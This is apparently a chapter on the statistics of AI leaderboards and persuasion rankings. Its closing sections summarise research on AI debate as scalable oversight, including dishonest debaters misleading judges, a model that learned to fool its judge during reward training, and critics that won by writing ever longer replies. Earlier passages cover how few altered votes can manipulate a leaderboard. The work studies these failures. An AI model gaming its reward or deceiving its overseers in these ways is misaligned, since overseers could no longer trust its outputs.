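Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated a leaderboard of six equally accurate models and checked it 200 times as the results came in. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of the runs, depending on the method.

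One solution measures the evidence that A is better than B by the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets on A. In a simple version, the gambler starts with one dollar and stakes a tenth of the current total before every vote, so the total grows by 10% when A wins and shrinks by 10% when A loses. If A is no better than B, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%. An analyst can therefore check after every vote, and stop and conclude that A is better as soon as the total reaches 20 dollars. If A wins 55% of the time, this typically takes about 600 votes.

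Khosravi and Huo's method applies to models that all answer the same test questions, not to pairwise votes. For votes, they cite Gu and colleagues (2026), who divide the allowed error rate by the number of ordered pairs of models. With 427 models, this raises the gambler's target from 20 dollars to about 3.6 million. Because the money grows exponentially, reaching that target takes only about five times as many votes.

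### How two votes can change the leader

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing two of the 57,477 votes in a public Chatbot Arena dataset, or 0.003% of the data, changes the top model. Their paper, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

Testing the removal of every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the method first estimates each vote's influence, which is how much the gap between two models would change without that vote. It then removes the most influential votes and refits the ratings exactly. The refit confirms each reported change of leader, but the search may miss smaller sets of votes whose removal would also change the leader.

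The two votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets have the most influence because they differ most from what the ratings predict. Even so, one such loss lowers the rating of a model with 5,000 votes by only about a sixth of an Elo point, while the rating's standard error is about five points. The two leading models must have been nearly tied, and an ordinary confidence interval for the gap would have shown that their order was uncertain.

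Huang and colleagues' test measures something different from sampling error. If A wins 51% of its votes against B, removing 2% of the votes, all of them wins for A, leaves the two models tied. This is true whether there are 1,000 votes or a million, but A's lead is well within sampling error in the first case and 20 standard errors in the second. Collecting more votes reduces sampling error but doesn't make the result more robust to removing a hand-picked 2%.

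Removing votes at random changes the ranking much less, because it removes wins and losses in proportion. When Huang and colleagues randomly removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, the top model stayed the same in 77% of trials. In the eight other datasets they tested, the top model never changed.

Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games also changed the top team, even though games aren't decided by voters with unusual tastes. But on MT-Bench, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's expert judges and carefully written questions may make its ranking more stable. Another possible reason is that it compares only six models, so the top two may be further apart.

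*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, May 2026) extended the test to adding and reversing votes. On the same Chatbot Arena data, reversing three votes or adding nine changed the leader. The paper's search needed five removals to do this, whereas Huang and colleagues had found a way with two. Under a stricter criterion, which required the lower-ranked model's interval to end up entirely above its rival's, overtaking took about 13 times as many changes on average. Randomly chosen changes hardly affected the order.

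They also removed every comparison involving the single most influential model, which was 6.2% of the data. This moved 28 other models, one of them by ten places, and changed five of the top ten. Some of this reordering is probably just nearly tied models changing places, so it would be useful to know how many models move when a random 6.2% of votes is removed.

These tests help readers find votes that deserve a closer look and judge how easily someone could manipulate a ranking. They don't give the probability that the ranking is wrong.

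### Getting more from the same votes

Bayesian shrinkage makes early ratings less erratic. If the true ratings of comparable models have a standard deviation of τ, and a new model's rating has a standard error of s, the best estimate keeps only part of its measured lead over the average:

shrunken lead = measured lead × τ²/(τ² + s²)

With τ = 50, a new model's lead of 80 points above average after 100 votes shrinks to 54 points. If the model has the same lead after 10,000 votes, it keeps almost all of the 80. Shrinkage also partly corrects the best-of-many bias described in the previous section.

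To use shrinkage, the analyst has to decide which models are comparable. New models tend to be better than old ones, so shrinking a new model's score towards the average of all 427 models would usually underrate it. The average of recent models is a better target. Shrinkage doesn't resolve the uncertainty about ranks either, since Mogstad and colleagues warn that Bayesian intervals for ranks, like bootstrap ones, perform poorly when models are nearly tied.

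Choosing the pairs well can greatly reduce the number of votes a ranking needs. The newcomer had 10,000 votes against one opponent, but its rating was uncertain by 68 points because that opponent had only 100 votes against everyone else. Moving 1,000 of the newcomer's votes to matches between that opponent and the other models would have reduced the margin to 22 points. Splitting the votes evenly between the two kinds of match would have reduced it to 14.

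Oyarhoseini and colleagues compared a version of Chatbot Arena's sampling rule with their own, which picks whichever pair would most narrow one chosen model's interval. After 12 extra votes, their rule had narrowed the interval by 0.37% on average, the Arena-style rule by 0.32% and random pairs by 0.02%. The Arena-style rule achieved most of the same gain over random pairs, and on one dataset it did better than theirs.

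Adaptive sampling, which chooses pairs based on earlier results, also has drawbacks. The confidence intervals need to account for how the pairs were chosen, and when the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong, changing how often each pair is compared can change the ranking.

Choosing the prompts is harder. Lee proves that if all kinds of prompt are about equally informative, no way of dividing votes among them does much better than following their natural proportions. Lee suggests using curated questions instead, arguing that they produce larger margins between models. The paper's figures don't clearly support this. The median margin was 28.5 percentage points on the curated MT-Bench and 32.1 on Chatbot Arena, although the two datasets compare different models.

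### Why n log n comparisons are not enough

Theoretical papers often say that ranking n models takes on the order of n log n comparisons. One source of this rule is that a site choosing pairs at random has to include about (log n)/n of all possible pairs, or about (n log n)/2 pairs, before every model is likely to be linked to every other, directly or through other models. Fang and colleagues describe results showing that, as n grows without limit, Bradley–Terry estimates can work with a number of pairs proportional to this minimum.

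Even if the number of votes needed is proportional to n log n, the multiplier can be very large. For 427 models, n log n is about 2,600 comparisons, or 12 votes per model. The standard error of the gap between two models would then be about 141 Elo points, giving a 95% interval of ±277. Arena's top 15 models are within 34 points of one another. An interval of ±5 points would take about 37,000 votes per model, or 7.9 million in total, which is roughly 3,000 times n log n. Even that figure assumes that the votes are independent and evenly spread over well-matched opponents.

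## Whether winning comparisons measures persuasion

A vote for the more convincing of two messages records perceived persuasiveness, or how persuasive a judge says a message is. A campaigner usually wants attitude change, which is how far a message moves its audience's beliefs, intentions or behaviour compared with a control group that never saw it.

A message can easily win a comparison without being the more persuasive one. Suppose 100 people compare two messages in favour of a carbon tax. Seventy of them already support the tax, and 60 of those prefer message A, which is rousing. Of the 30 sceptics, 20 prefer message B, which deals with the cost to households. A wins by 70 votes to 30. But if B changes the minds of five sceptics and A changes none, B is the more persuasive message.

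### How often ratings pick the better message

Communication researchers have long argued about this problem, because health campaigns often choose between draft advertisements by asking people how convincing each one is. In 2018 Daniel O'Keefe of Northwestern University reviewed 151 pairs of messages with data on both perceived persuasiveness and actual effects. The message that people rated higher was also more effective in 58% of pairs, which O'Keefe called no better than chance.

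That verdict is a close call. A rate of 58% in 151 pairs means either 87 or 88 pairs. If ratings predicted no better than chance and the pairs were independent, a result at least that far from half would occur about 7% of the time for 87 pairs and 5% for 88. The 95% interval runs from roughly 50% to 66%. The pairs were probably not all independent, though, because a study of three messages yields three pairs, and an error in measuring one message affects two of them. Allowing for this would widen the interval, so O'Keefe was probably right that the result isn't significant. But the interval reaches 66%, so the result doesn't show that ratings are useless.

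Errors in measuring the actual effects also pull the figure towards 50%. If the better message has an advantage of a fifth of a standard deviation and each message has 50 readers, the better message will come out ahead in only 84% of studies. Even perfect ratings would therefore match the measured winner only that often. Under these conditions, an observed 58% would mean that the higher-rated message is truly better about 62% of the time, which is still poor for anyone choosing between two advertisements.

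The evidence for ratings is weaker in O'Keefe's other summary. Across 35 studies, the average rank correlation between messages' perceived and actual persuasiveness was −0.05, or practically zero.

### A correlation across people can mislead

The best-known evidence for ratings comes from *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2007). Dillard, Weber and Vail found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude across 40 cases, which they corrected upwards to allow for unreliable measurement. They concluded that ratings are valuable for testing campaign messages.

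O'Keefe objects that this is a correlation across people. It shows that people who rate a message highly tend to hold attitudes closer to the message's, whereas a campaign needs to know whether messages with high ratings have larger effects. An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Four people see each of three messages, and each person gives a rating and then has a measured effect:

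| Message | Rating and effect for each person | Average rating | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 and 48, 62 and 58, 72 and 68, 82 and 78 | 67 | 63 |
| B | 50 and 50, 60 and 60, 70 and 70, 80 and 80 | 65 | 65 |
| C | 78 and 82, 68 and 72, 58 and 62, 48 and 52 | 63 | 67 |

Across the 12 people, the correlation between rating and effect is 0.96. Yet the messages rank A, B, C by rating and C, B, A by effect.

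The arithmetic shows why. A correlation adds up products of deviations from the average, which is 65 for both columns. Differences among people who saw the same message contribute 1,500 to the sum, and differences between messages contribute −32. The squared deviations add up to 1,532 for ratings and for effects, so

correlation = (1,500 − 32) / 1,532 = 0.96

The messages are in exactly the wrong order, but they differ so much less than the people do that the correlation hardly registers it.

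Across people, finding a message convincing can correlate with later behavior even when the message has no effect. A smoker who has already set a date to quit may find an anti-smoking advertisement convincing, while a committed smoker finds it silly. Six months later, more of the people who found the advertisement convincing have quit, but they would have quit without seeing it.

*Message-level Claims Require Message-level Data Analyses* calls the mistake the atomistic fallacy, which means drawing conclusions about groups from data on individuals. It resembles Simpson's paradox, in which correlations across people change when the data are split into subgroups, but here the unit of analysis changes from people to messages. In one of the paper's examples, from research on charity appeals, people who felt more shame were more willing to donate, but appeals that aroused more shame did not raise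 willingness to donate.

The same problem affects the ranking of AI models. Even if people who rate a chatbot's arguments highly change their minds more often, the chatbot with the highest ratings may not change the most minds.

### What defenders of ratings reply

Three commentaries answered O'Keefe's review in 2018. Cappella defended ratings as a reliable, valid and efficient measure, and Noar, Barker and Yzer pointed to the variety of measures and designs in the underlying studies. In *Evidence of the real-world effectiveness of public health media campaigns*, Davis and Duke (2018) argued that the success of real campaigns supports using ratings to plan them. But a campaign's success doesn't show that its planners chose the best advertisements, because nobody knows how the rejected ones would have done.

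A better objection is that the questionnaires measure different things. In some, readers judge the message itself, such as whether it grabs attention, while in others they judge its effect on them, such as whether it discourages them from vaping. The second kind is closer to what campaign planners want to know, and a review that combines both could hide the value of the second.

Another defence is that finding a message effective leads to persuasion, not the reverse. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* (2007) fitted statistical models to people's responses to fear appeals, and the results favoured this view. But this evidence also comes from differences between people, so it can't show which message works better.

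The strongest reply comes from a randomised trial of vaping prevention advertisements from *The Real Cost*, a US government campaign. *Impact of Vaping Prevention Advertisements on US Adolescents* reports that the advertisements made teenagers less susceptible to vaping. The trial randomly assigned 1,514 adolescents to watch advertisements about harm to health, advertisements about addiction, or, as a control, neutral videos about vaping products. Each participant watched three videos a week for three weeks and answered a final survey a week later.

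Participants' ratings of the videos also matched the effects on average. The campaign advertisements scored 3.89 out of 5 for their perceived effect on the viewer, against 2.91 for the neutral videos. At the final survey, the groups that saw the campaign averaged 2.18 on a four-point scale of susceptibility, against 2.36 for the control group. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable, perceived effects accounted for the whole difference. Ratings of the message itself, such as whether it was informative, accounted for 17%.

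*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon et al., 2025) cites these results against the critics to defend its own use of ratings to measure how persuasive political advertisements were. In three studies with 432 to 669 participants each, people rated advertisements tailored to their personality as more persuasive than others, and a pop-up warning made no meaningful difference.

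The vaping trial is weaker evidence for ratings than it seems. Its mediation estimate multiplies the advertisements' effect on ratings by the association between ratings and susceptibility among similar participants. That association is a correlation across people, so O'Keefe's objection applies to it too.

The comparison with neutral videos was also an easy test. A ranking has to separate messages that are all meant to persuade, and the trial included one such comparison. Participants rated the health advertisements higher on perceived effect than the addiction advertisements (3.99 against 3.80). Susceptibility was slightly lower in the health group (2.16 against 2.21), a difference that chance could easily produce. If the true difference is as small as the observed one, about a twentieth of a standard deviation, confirming it would take about 6,300 people per group.

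*Effects of Vaping Prevention Messages on Electronic Vapor Product Beliefs* randomly assigned 569 young adults in Vermont to messages about vaping or about sun safety. Those who saw the vaping messages rated them well, but their beliefs and behaviour didn't differ detectably from the other group's. With 569 people, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.24 standard deviations. The effect in the larger trial was only 0.17, so the Vermont messages may have had a similar effect that this trial missed.

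### PERSUASIO

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) ranked the same debaters by votes and by formal rules. The study's platform, PERSUASIO, hosted 192 written debates about government intervention in British healthcare, immigration and welfare. The 22 debaters were 13 computer science students and nine AI configurations. The configurations were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each run alone, as a team of cooperating agents, and as a team that could also look up political arguments in a database. In 144 debates both sides were AI, in 36 a student faced an AI, and in 12 both sides were students.

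The formal ranking follows a theory of dialogue that Henry Prakken published in 2006. A debater can make a claim, ask why, give a reason, question a statement, concede a point or retract one. Each side's commitments are recorded. A debater loses by conceding the opponent's original claim or retracting their own. If neither happens within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a student takes part, the debate is a draw.

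For the other ranking, people recruited online read two four-turn excerpts from different debates and chose the one in which the first speaker argued more persuasively. The first speaker took the same political side in both. Robinson and colleagues drew six excerpt pairs for each of the 231 pairs of debaters, or 1,386 in total. Seven people judged each excerpt pair, giving 9,702 judgements. The researchers then fitted one Bradley–Terry model to these judgements and another to the debate results.

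All nine AI configurations finished above all 13 students in the votes. In the formal ranking, a student came first:

| Debater | Rank by votes | Formal rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, team with database | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, team with database | 2 | 14 |
| Mistral Medium alone | 8 | 2 |
| Student 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Student 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Student 9 | 22 | 10 |

Robinson and colleagues conclude that the AI systems' rhetorical fluency exceeds the strength of their arguments, while humans remain competitive on formal grounds. They write that humans hold six of the top ten places in the formal ranking, but their table shows five. Students also hold all of the bottom eight places. The average formal rank is 8.0 for the AI configurations and 13.9 for the students, so the AI side did better by this measure too.

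Counting the pairs of debaters that the two rankings put in the same order gives a different picture of the disagreement:

| Pairs of debaters | Number | Same order in both rankings |
|---|---|---|
| An AI and a student | 117 | 90 (77%) |
| Two students | 78 | 39 (50%) |
| Two AI configurations | 36 | 14 (39%) |

The rankings mostly place the AI configurations above the students. Within each group, they agree no more often than expected by chance, so the votes don't help identify which AI debater wins under the formal rules.

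One possible reason is that the formal ranking is mostly noise. The students made 60 appearances, or fewer than five debates each. Even against opponents with well-measured ratings, five debates leave a standard error of about 155 Elo points if none is drawn. Robinson and colleagues point out that both datasets have more than n log n, or 68, comparisons, but as the previous section showed, that doesn't guarantee a precise ranking. They report no confidence intervals and acknowledge that they can't say which differences exceed chance.

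The formal result also depends on who admits defeat, because each AI debater judged for itself whether it had made a concession or retraction that should end the debate. A debater that never concedes can only win or draw, however bad its arguments are, and one that accepts a good point may lose. Robinson and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest testing a neutral adjudicator. Mistral Medium's second place needs particular caution because that configuration never debated a human.

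The votes are more precise, but less precise than 9,702 independent judgements would be. Seven people judged each excerpt pair, so their votes are clustered and the design effect applies. Many excerpts also came from the same few debates. An average student has 882 votes, all based on fewer than five debates, so one bad afternoon could lower the student's rating against every opponent.

Clustering can't explain why the nine AI configurations took the top nine places, though. If all 22 debaters were equally persuasive, the chance of that result would be one in 497,420. The nine share three underlying models, so the true chance is higher, but the gap between these systems and these students is very probably real.

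Robinson and colleagues also claim that the ranking by votes is stable across demographic groups. This is harder to judge from their figures, because they compared each group's ranking with an overall ranking that includes the group's own votes. Women cast 58% of the votes, and their ranking ordered only 2.6% of pairs of debaters differently from the overall one. People over 70 cast 2%, and their ranking differed on 22.1% of pairs. Much of this contrast probably reflects group size, since women's votes make up most of the total. A better test would compare each group with everyone outside it, using equal numbers of votes.

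Neither ranking measures attitude change. The voters didn't report their opinions on immigration or welfare before and after reading, and a student who concedes an assigned position hasn't necessarily changed their mind. PERSUASIO therefore shows that two indirect measures of persuasion can disagree, but it can't show which is more accurate.

### What a randomised trial measures

A trial of attitude change assigns people at random to a message or to a control group and then measures their attitudes. Write Y_i(1) for person i's attitude after the message and Y_i(0) for the attitude the same person would have had without it. The average treatment effect is the average difference across everyone:

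average treatment effect = average of [Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)]

Nobody can observe the same person's attitude both with and without the message. Randomly assigning people to see the message or not makes the two groups alike on average beforehand, so the difference between their average attitudes afterwards estimates the message's effect. Carbon tax supporters end up in both groups, so their existing enthusiasm cancels out on average.

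To compare two AI models, the researcher assigns some people to model A and others to model B. The difference between the models' effects is

effect of A − effect of B = average attitude in group A − average attitude in group B

The control group cancels out of this formula, so researchers can rank models without one. They still need a control group to find out whether either model persuades anyone.

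Carrella and colleagues describe an experiment in which people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds of opinion change were 81.7% higher than in debates between people. If human debaters changed 30% of minds, GPT-4 would change about 44%. Without personal information, GPT-4 still did better than the human debaters, but by much less. The result agrees with PERSUASIO's votes, in which AI also beat humans, but it can't confirm the order of the AI configurations, which a model leaderboard is meant to show.

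Competing messages tend to differ only slightly in persuasiveness. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, examined 1,149 studies of 30 message design choices, such as whether to tell a story or cite statistics. For each choice, they calculated the average difference in persuasiveness between the two options, expressed as a correlation, r. The median of these averages was about 0.10. Both messages may still be highly persuasive, since r here measures only the difference between them.

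An r of 0.10 corresponds to a standardised difference of

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) ≈ 0.20

or a fifth of a standard deviation. If attitudes follow a normal curve, a random person from the better message's group then has a more favourable attitude than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time. For 80% power at the 5% level, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 390 people

Comparing two models therefore takes about 780 people. Ranking ten models takes 3,900, or about 8,300 with a Bonferroni correction for the 45 pairs. If the models differ by half as much, these numbers quadruple. The need for so many people is probably a large part of the appeal of pairwise votes, since each voter sees both messages and gives an immediate answer.

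Measuring attitudes before the message as well as after reduces the number of people a trial needs. If the two measurements correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first removes 64% of the variance, and 140 people per group are enough. Researchers also don't need to follow people for months to see how they behave. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared results within 317 studies and found that messages' relative effectiveness was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

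A large trial on one topic can give the wrong answer for another. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated 95% prediction intervals, which show where the result of a new study is likely to fall, whereas confidence intervals show only where the average is likely to be. The prediction intervals typically included both positive and negative values, so the option that is better on average will sometimes be worse, even when researchers specify the conditions under which it should work. If AI models behave like other sources of messages, a model that wins on immigration could lose on vaccination. A trial meant to rank models should therefore spread its participants over many topics.

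### AI judges of persuasion

An AI judge that could predict which messages change people's minds could save researchers the cost of recruiting thousands of participants. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested whether one can, using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes the poster's view, the poster marks the reply with the Greek letter delta.

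The test used 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair responded to the same post, but only one earned a delta. Eight AI models read each reply separately and decided whether it would change the poster's view. Their agreement with the posters, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Kappa is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The models were right 54% to 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

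If a model always picked a reply it had accepted over one it had rejected, and guessed when both verdicts were the same, it would pick the successful reply in the same 54% to 59% of pairs. Asking the models to compare the replies side by side might give better results, but Chen and colleagues didn't test that.

Some of the errors were systematic. The posters were more likely to change their minds when a reply brought in new content, while the AI models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. Confident wording helped persuade the posters but had no detectable effect on the models' judgments. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. Both favoured longer replies. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters, so a panel of them would probably repeat the same mistakes.

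The models also differed in how easily they were convinced. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite tended to accept replies that had failed, and GLM-4.7 tended to reject replies that had succeeded. All eight models became harder to convince when Chen and colleagues asked them to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer instead of playing the poster.

The forum is a hard and perhaps unfair test, because each delta records one person's reaction, which may depend on things no judge could know from the text. Some replies may have failed because the poster never read them. A human reader might not have done much better at predicting deltas.

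Even random errors by the judge would shrink the gap between two models. Suppose model A writes the more persuasive reply in 60% of comparisons with model B, and an AI judge picks the more persuasive reply 59% of the time whichever model wrote it. A then wins

0.60 × 0.59 + 0.40 × 0.41 = 51.8%

of the judge's comparisons. A's lead shrinks from 70 Elo points to about 13, and detecting it takes roughly 30 times as many comparisons. That may be affordable with an AI judge. But if B's replies stay closer to the original post, which AI judges like and people don't, B could come out ahead.

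### When a pairwise ranking is a fair proxy

A pairwise ranking is most likely to track attitude change when the differences between messages are large. The vaping ratings easily separated a professional campaign from neutral videos, and PERSUASIO's voters separated AI debaters from students. It is reasonable to use such a ranking to weed out weak persuaders, but we have much less reason to trust it for choosing among leading models whose arguments are all fluent.

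The voters should also belong to the audience the messages are meant to persuade. For the carbon tax, that means counting sceptics' votes separately from supporters'. Voters should see what the audience would see, such as a whole conversation instead of four turns from the middle. Asking them which message did more to change their own view is probably better than asking which was more persuasive, because perceived effects tracked the vaping results more closely than opinions of the message did. Length and formatting also need attention, because voters may reward a polished answer that changes nobody's mind.

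The ranking itself still needs a direct check. Researchers can run a randomised trial on some of the models, across many topics, and compare the order of their treatment effects with their order in the votes. The correlation has to be across models, not voters. With ten models, a Spearman correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, and each treatment effect must be precise enough to rank the models reliably. Researchers also need to repeat the check when a new kind of model appears, because developers who train on votes may find ways to win them that don't change minds.

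## Whether winning debates measures truthfulness

PERSUASIO's policy debates had no correct side, but when two AI models debate a factual question, one of them is defending a wrong answer. Researchers can then count who won and also check whether the judge picked the right answer. In the usual set-up, the judge sees a question with two possible answers, and each debater argues for one. The judge knows less than the debaters, for example because the question is about a short story that only they can read.

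Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A judge who couldn't answer the question alone might still notice when one debater exposes a flaw in the other's case. If it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie, models trained to win debates should learn to tell the truth. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) describe the hope that whenever neither debater could do better by changing strategy, both would be telling the truth as convincingly as possible. Better debaters would then lead judges to the truth more often.

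### Skill, truth advantage and judge accuracy

Debating skill is the ability to win whichever side one defends. The truth advantage is the extra log-odds of winning that a debater gains from defending the correct answer. Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer. If we call the debater with the correct answer "honest", whatever it believes, then

log-odds that the honest debater wins = skill gap + truth advantage

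The skill gap is the honest debater's skill minus the dishonest one's. The judge is right exactly when the honest debater wins, so the formula also gives judge accuracy. Suppose the truth advantage is 0.8, or 139 Elo points:

| Skill gap | Log-odds | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side 0.8 stronger | 1.6 | 83% |
| Equal debaters | 0.8 | 69% |
| Dishonest side 0.8 stronger | 0 | 50% |
| Dishonest side 1.6 stronger | −0.8 | 31% |

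Now suppose debater A is 0.8 more skilled than B, and they swap sides on every question. A wins 83% of debates when honest and 50% when dishonest, or 67% overall. If the truth advantage were −0.8 instead of 0.8, A would win 50% when honest and 83% when dishonest, again 67% overall. The skill ranking is the same in both cases, but equally skilled debaters lead the judge to the truth 69% of the time in the first case and 31% in the second. A skill ranking alone is therefore no evidence about truth. For debate to work as hoped, the truth advantage must also be positive, and preferably grow as debaters improve, which only experiments can establish.

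### More persuasive debaters, more accurate judges

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues built 20 debaters of varying skill from four language models. To make a model more persuasive without retraining it, they had it write up to 32 versions of each argument and kept the one that an AI model standing in for the judge rated most convincing. The judge couldn't read the science-fiction stories being debated, but a tool marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in them.

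The tournament had 40 matches, each covering 291 questions, and the debaters in a match argued both sides of every question. Khan and colleagues averaged each pair's win rate over the two assignments and chose the Elo ratings that minimised

Σ (predicted win rate − actual win rate)²

They then split each debater into two players, one that always defends the correct answer and one that always defends the wrong answer. If debater i has a correct rating C_i and an incorrect rating I_i, then

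P(honest i beats dishonest j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((I_j − C_i)/400))

and C_i − I_i is i's own truth advantage in Elo points. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, debaters did better when they had the correct answer, and the higher-rated ones had larger truth advantages.

To measure judge accuracy, Khan and colleagues had copies of the same model debate each other on 400 different questions. The skill gap between copies is zero, so accuracy depends only on the truth advantage. Accuracy rose with the debaters' Elo rating. When GPT-4-Turbo debated itself, picking the best of 16 versions of each argument, the AI judge was right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without a debate. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without one. If all questions were equally difficult, accuracies of 76% and 88% would correspond to truth advantages of roughly 200 and 350 Elo points.

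The link between Elo and accuracy seems looser for human judges. That version of GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141 from AI judges, and GPT-4 debaters led people to the right answer in 86% to 92% of debates across several experiments. Two debaters with ratings of 79 and −60 produced lower accuracy, as expected, but their results were very similar despite the 139-point gap.

Persuasive skill alone doesn't lead judges to the truth. Khan and colleagues also tested consultancy, in which a single model defends one answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions it. As consultants became more persuasive, judges became less accurate, because picking the most convincing version of each argument helped wrong answers more than right ones. Debate probably helps because the judge also hears evidence for the other side. Rebuttals seem to matter less, since extra rounds of debate didn't make the AI judges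 more accurate.

The verified quotations also helped the debater arguing for the correct answer. Without them, the judge's accuracy fell because a dishonest debater could invent a different story. The debaters had also received training that encourages honesty, and they sometimes conceded when arguing for the wrong answer. If a model always conceded in that position, the judge would be 100% accurate, but only because the model refused to lie. Khan and colleagues adjusted their instructions to make concessions rarer. Even so, part of the advantage they measured for the correct answer may reflect a reluctance to lie that a deceptive model wouldn't share.

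### Why the effect shrank on other questions

Kenton and colleagues repeated the exercise on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science. They compared five debaters, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro choosing the best of four arguments. They based the ratings on 512 pairings of opening arguments, judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro, and fitted them by maximum likelihood, which they found handled small numbers of games better than squared error. Their formula divides the rating gap by 500 instead of 400, so a 100-point lead means a 61% win rate, not 64%. Multiplying their ratings by 0.8 makes them comparable with Khan's.

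All five debaters had a positive truth advantage, but it didn't clearly grow with skill. When the judge couldn't see the source article, higher-rated debaters made the judge somewhat more accurate. Ratings and accuracies both varied less when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

The likely reason is that a judge who can work on the question directly depends less on the debaters. This can be written as

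log-odds that the judge is right = b + w(skill gap + truth advantage)

where b is the judge's own leaning towards the correct answer and w is the weight it gives the arguments. A judge who hasn't read the story might have b = 0 and w = 1. Doubling the truth advantage from 0.4 to 0.8 then raises accuracy between equal debaters from 60% to 69%. A judge who can check the mathematics might have b = 1.2 and w = 0.3, and the same doubling raises accuracy only from 79% to 81%. A small w also shrinks the measured differences in skill, which fits the narrower range of ratings on these questions.

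Noise may have hidden part of the trend. In the 512 debates, each of the five debaters defended the correct answer and the wrong answer about 100 times each. The standard error of each truth advantage is therefore roughly 50 points on the usual Elo scale, and larger when the results are split by type of question.

A judge with the same information as the debaters may do just as well without a debate. On questions where the judge had this information, debate improved GPT-3.5's accuracy over answering alone (p = 0.037), but the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro was not significant (p = 0.1).

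### Debaters who believe what they argue

A model that defends a wrong answer isn't lying if it believes the answer. So before the debates in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues measured what the models believed. They asked four models 300 moral and other subjective questions several times, with different wordings, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. Each pair of models then debated both sides, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

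Of the four models Carro and colleagues compared, OpenAI's o3 had the highest Elo rating, 111, and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest, −88. When the researchers calculated separate ratings for arguing for and against a model's own beliefs, all four models had higher ratings when arguing for them. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it judged the ones against the model's beliefs to be clearer, more relevant and better supported.

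The judge's opinions could explain both results. In the simultaneous debates, an average of 84.5% of the judge's 24 verdicts on each question favored the same answer, whereas coin flips would give about 58%. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. If the four debaters and the judge mostly agree on a moral question, whoever argues for the shared view tends to win, even with weaker arguments. A better test would use questions on which the debaters disagree, or adjust for the opinion the judge held before the debate.

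If debaters do argue better for what they believe, debate works worst when they are mistaken. Suppose arguing for the correct answer adds 0.8 to a debater's log-odds of winning, and arguing for one's own belief adds 0.5. When two copies of a model both believe the correct answer, the copy arguing for it has log-odds of 1.3, and the judge is right 79% of the time. When both believe the wrong answer, the log-odds for the copy arguing for the correct one fall to 0.3, and the judge's accuracy falls to 57%. The study can't show whether this happens, because it used subjective questions, which have no known answers to check the judge against.

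### Training models to win

The 2024 experiments selected persuasive arguments but didn't train the debaters. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker judge model's verdicts as the reward. When the model trained without an opponent, its reward kept rising while its solutions got worse, because it learned to fool the judge. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic arguing that the solution was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the share of correct solutions peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%.

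But this worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the critic's length. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote ever longer replies and won almost every debate. If two thirds of the solutions are correct, a judge who always sides with the critic is right only a third of the time, even though the critic wins every debate. Khan and colleagues had also found that longer arguments raised a debater's Elo rating, so they capped each argument at 150 words.

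In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a judge assess solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles. They tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge, and the critic was free to agree with the solution. They scored the judge with equal weight on correct and incorrect solutions. In three pairs, adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points over hearing only from the model that wrote the solution. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because a critic that knows no more than the judge has little to add.

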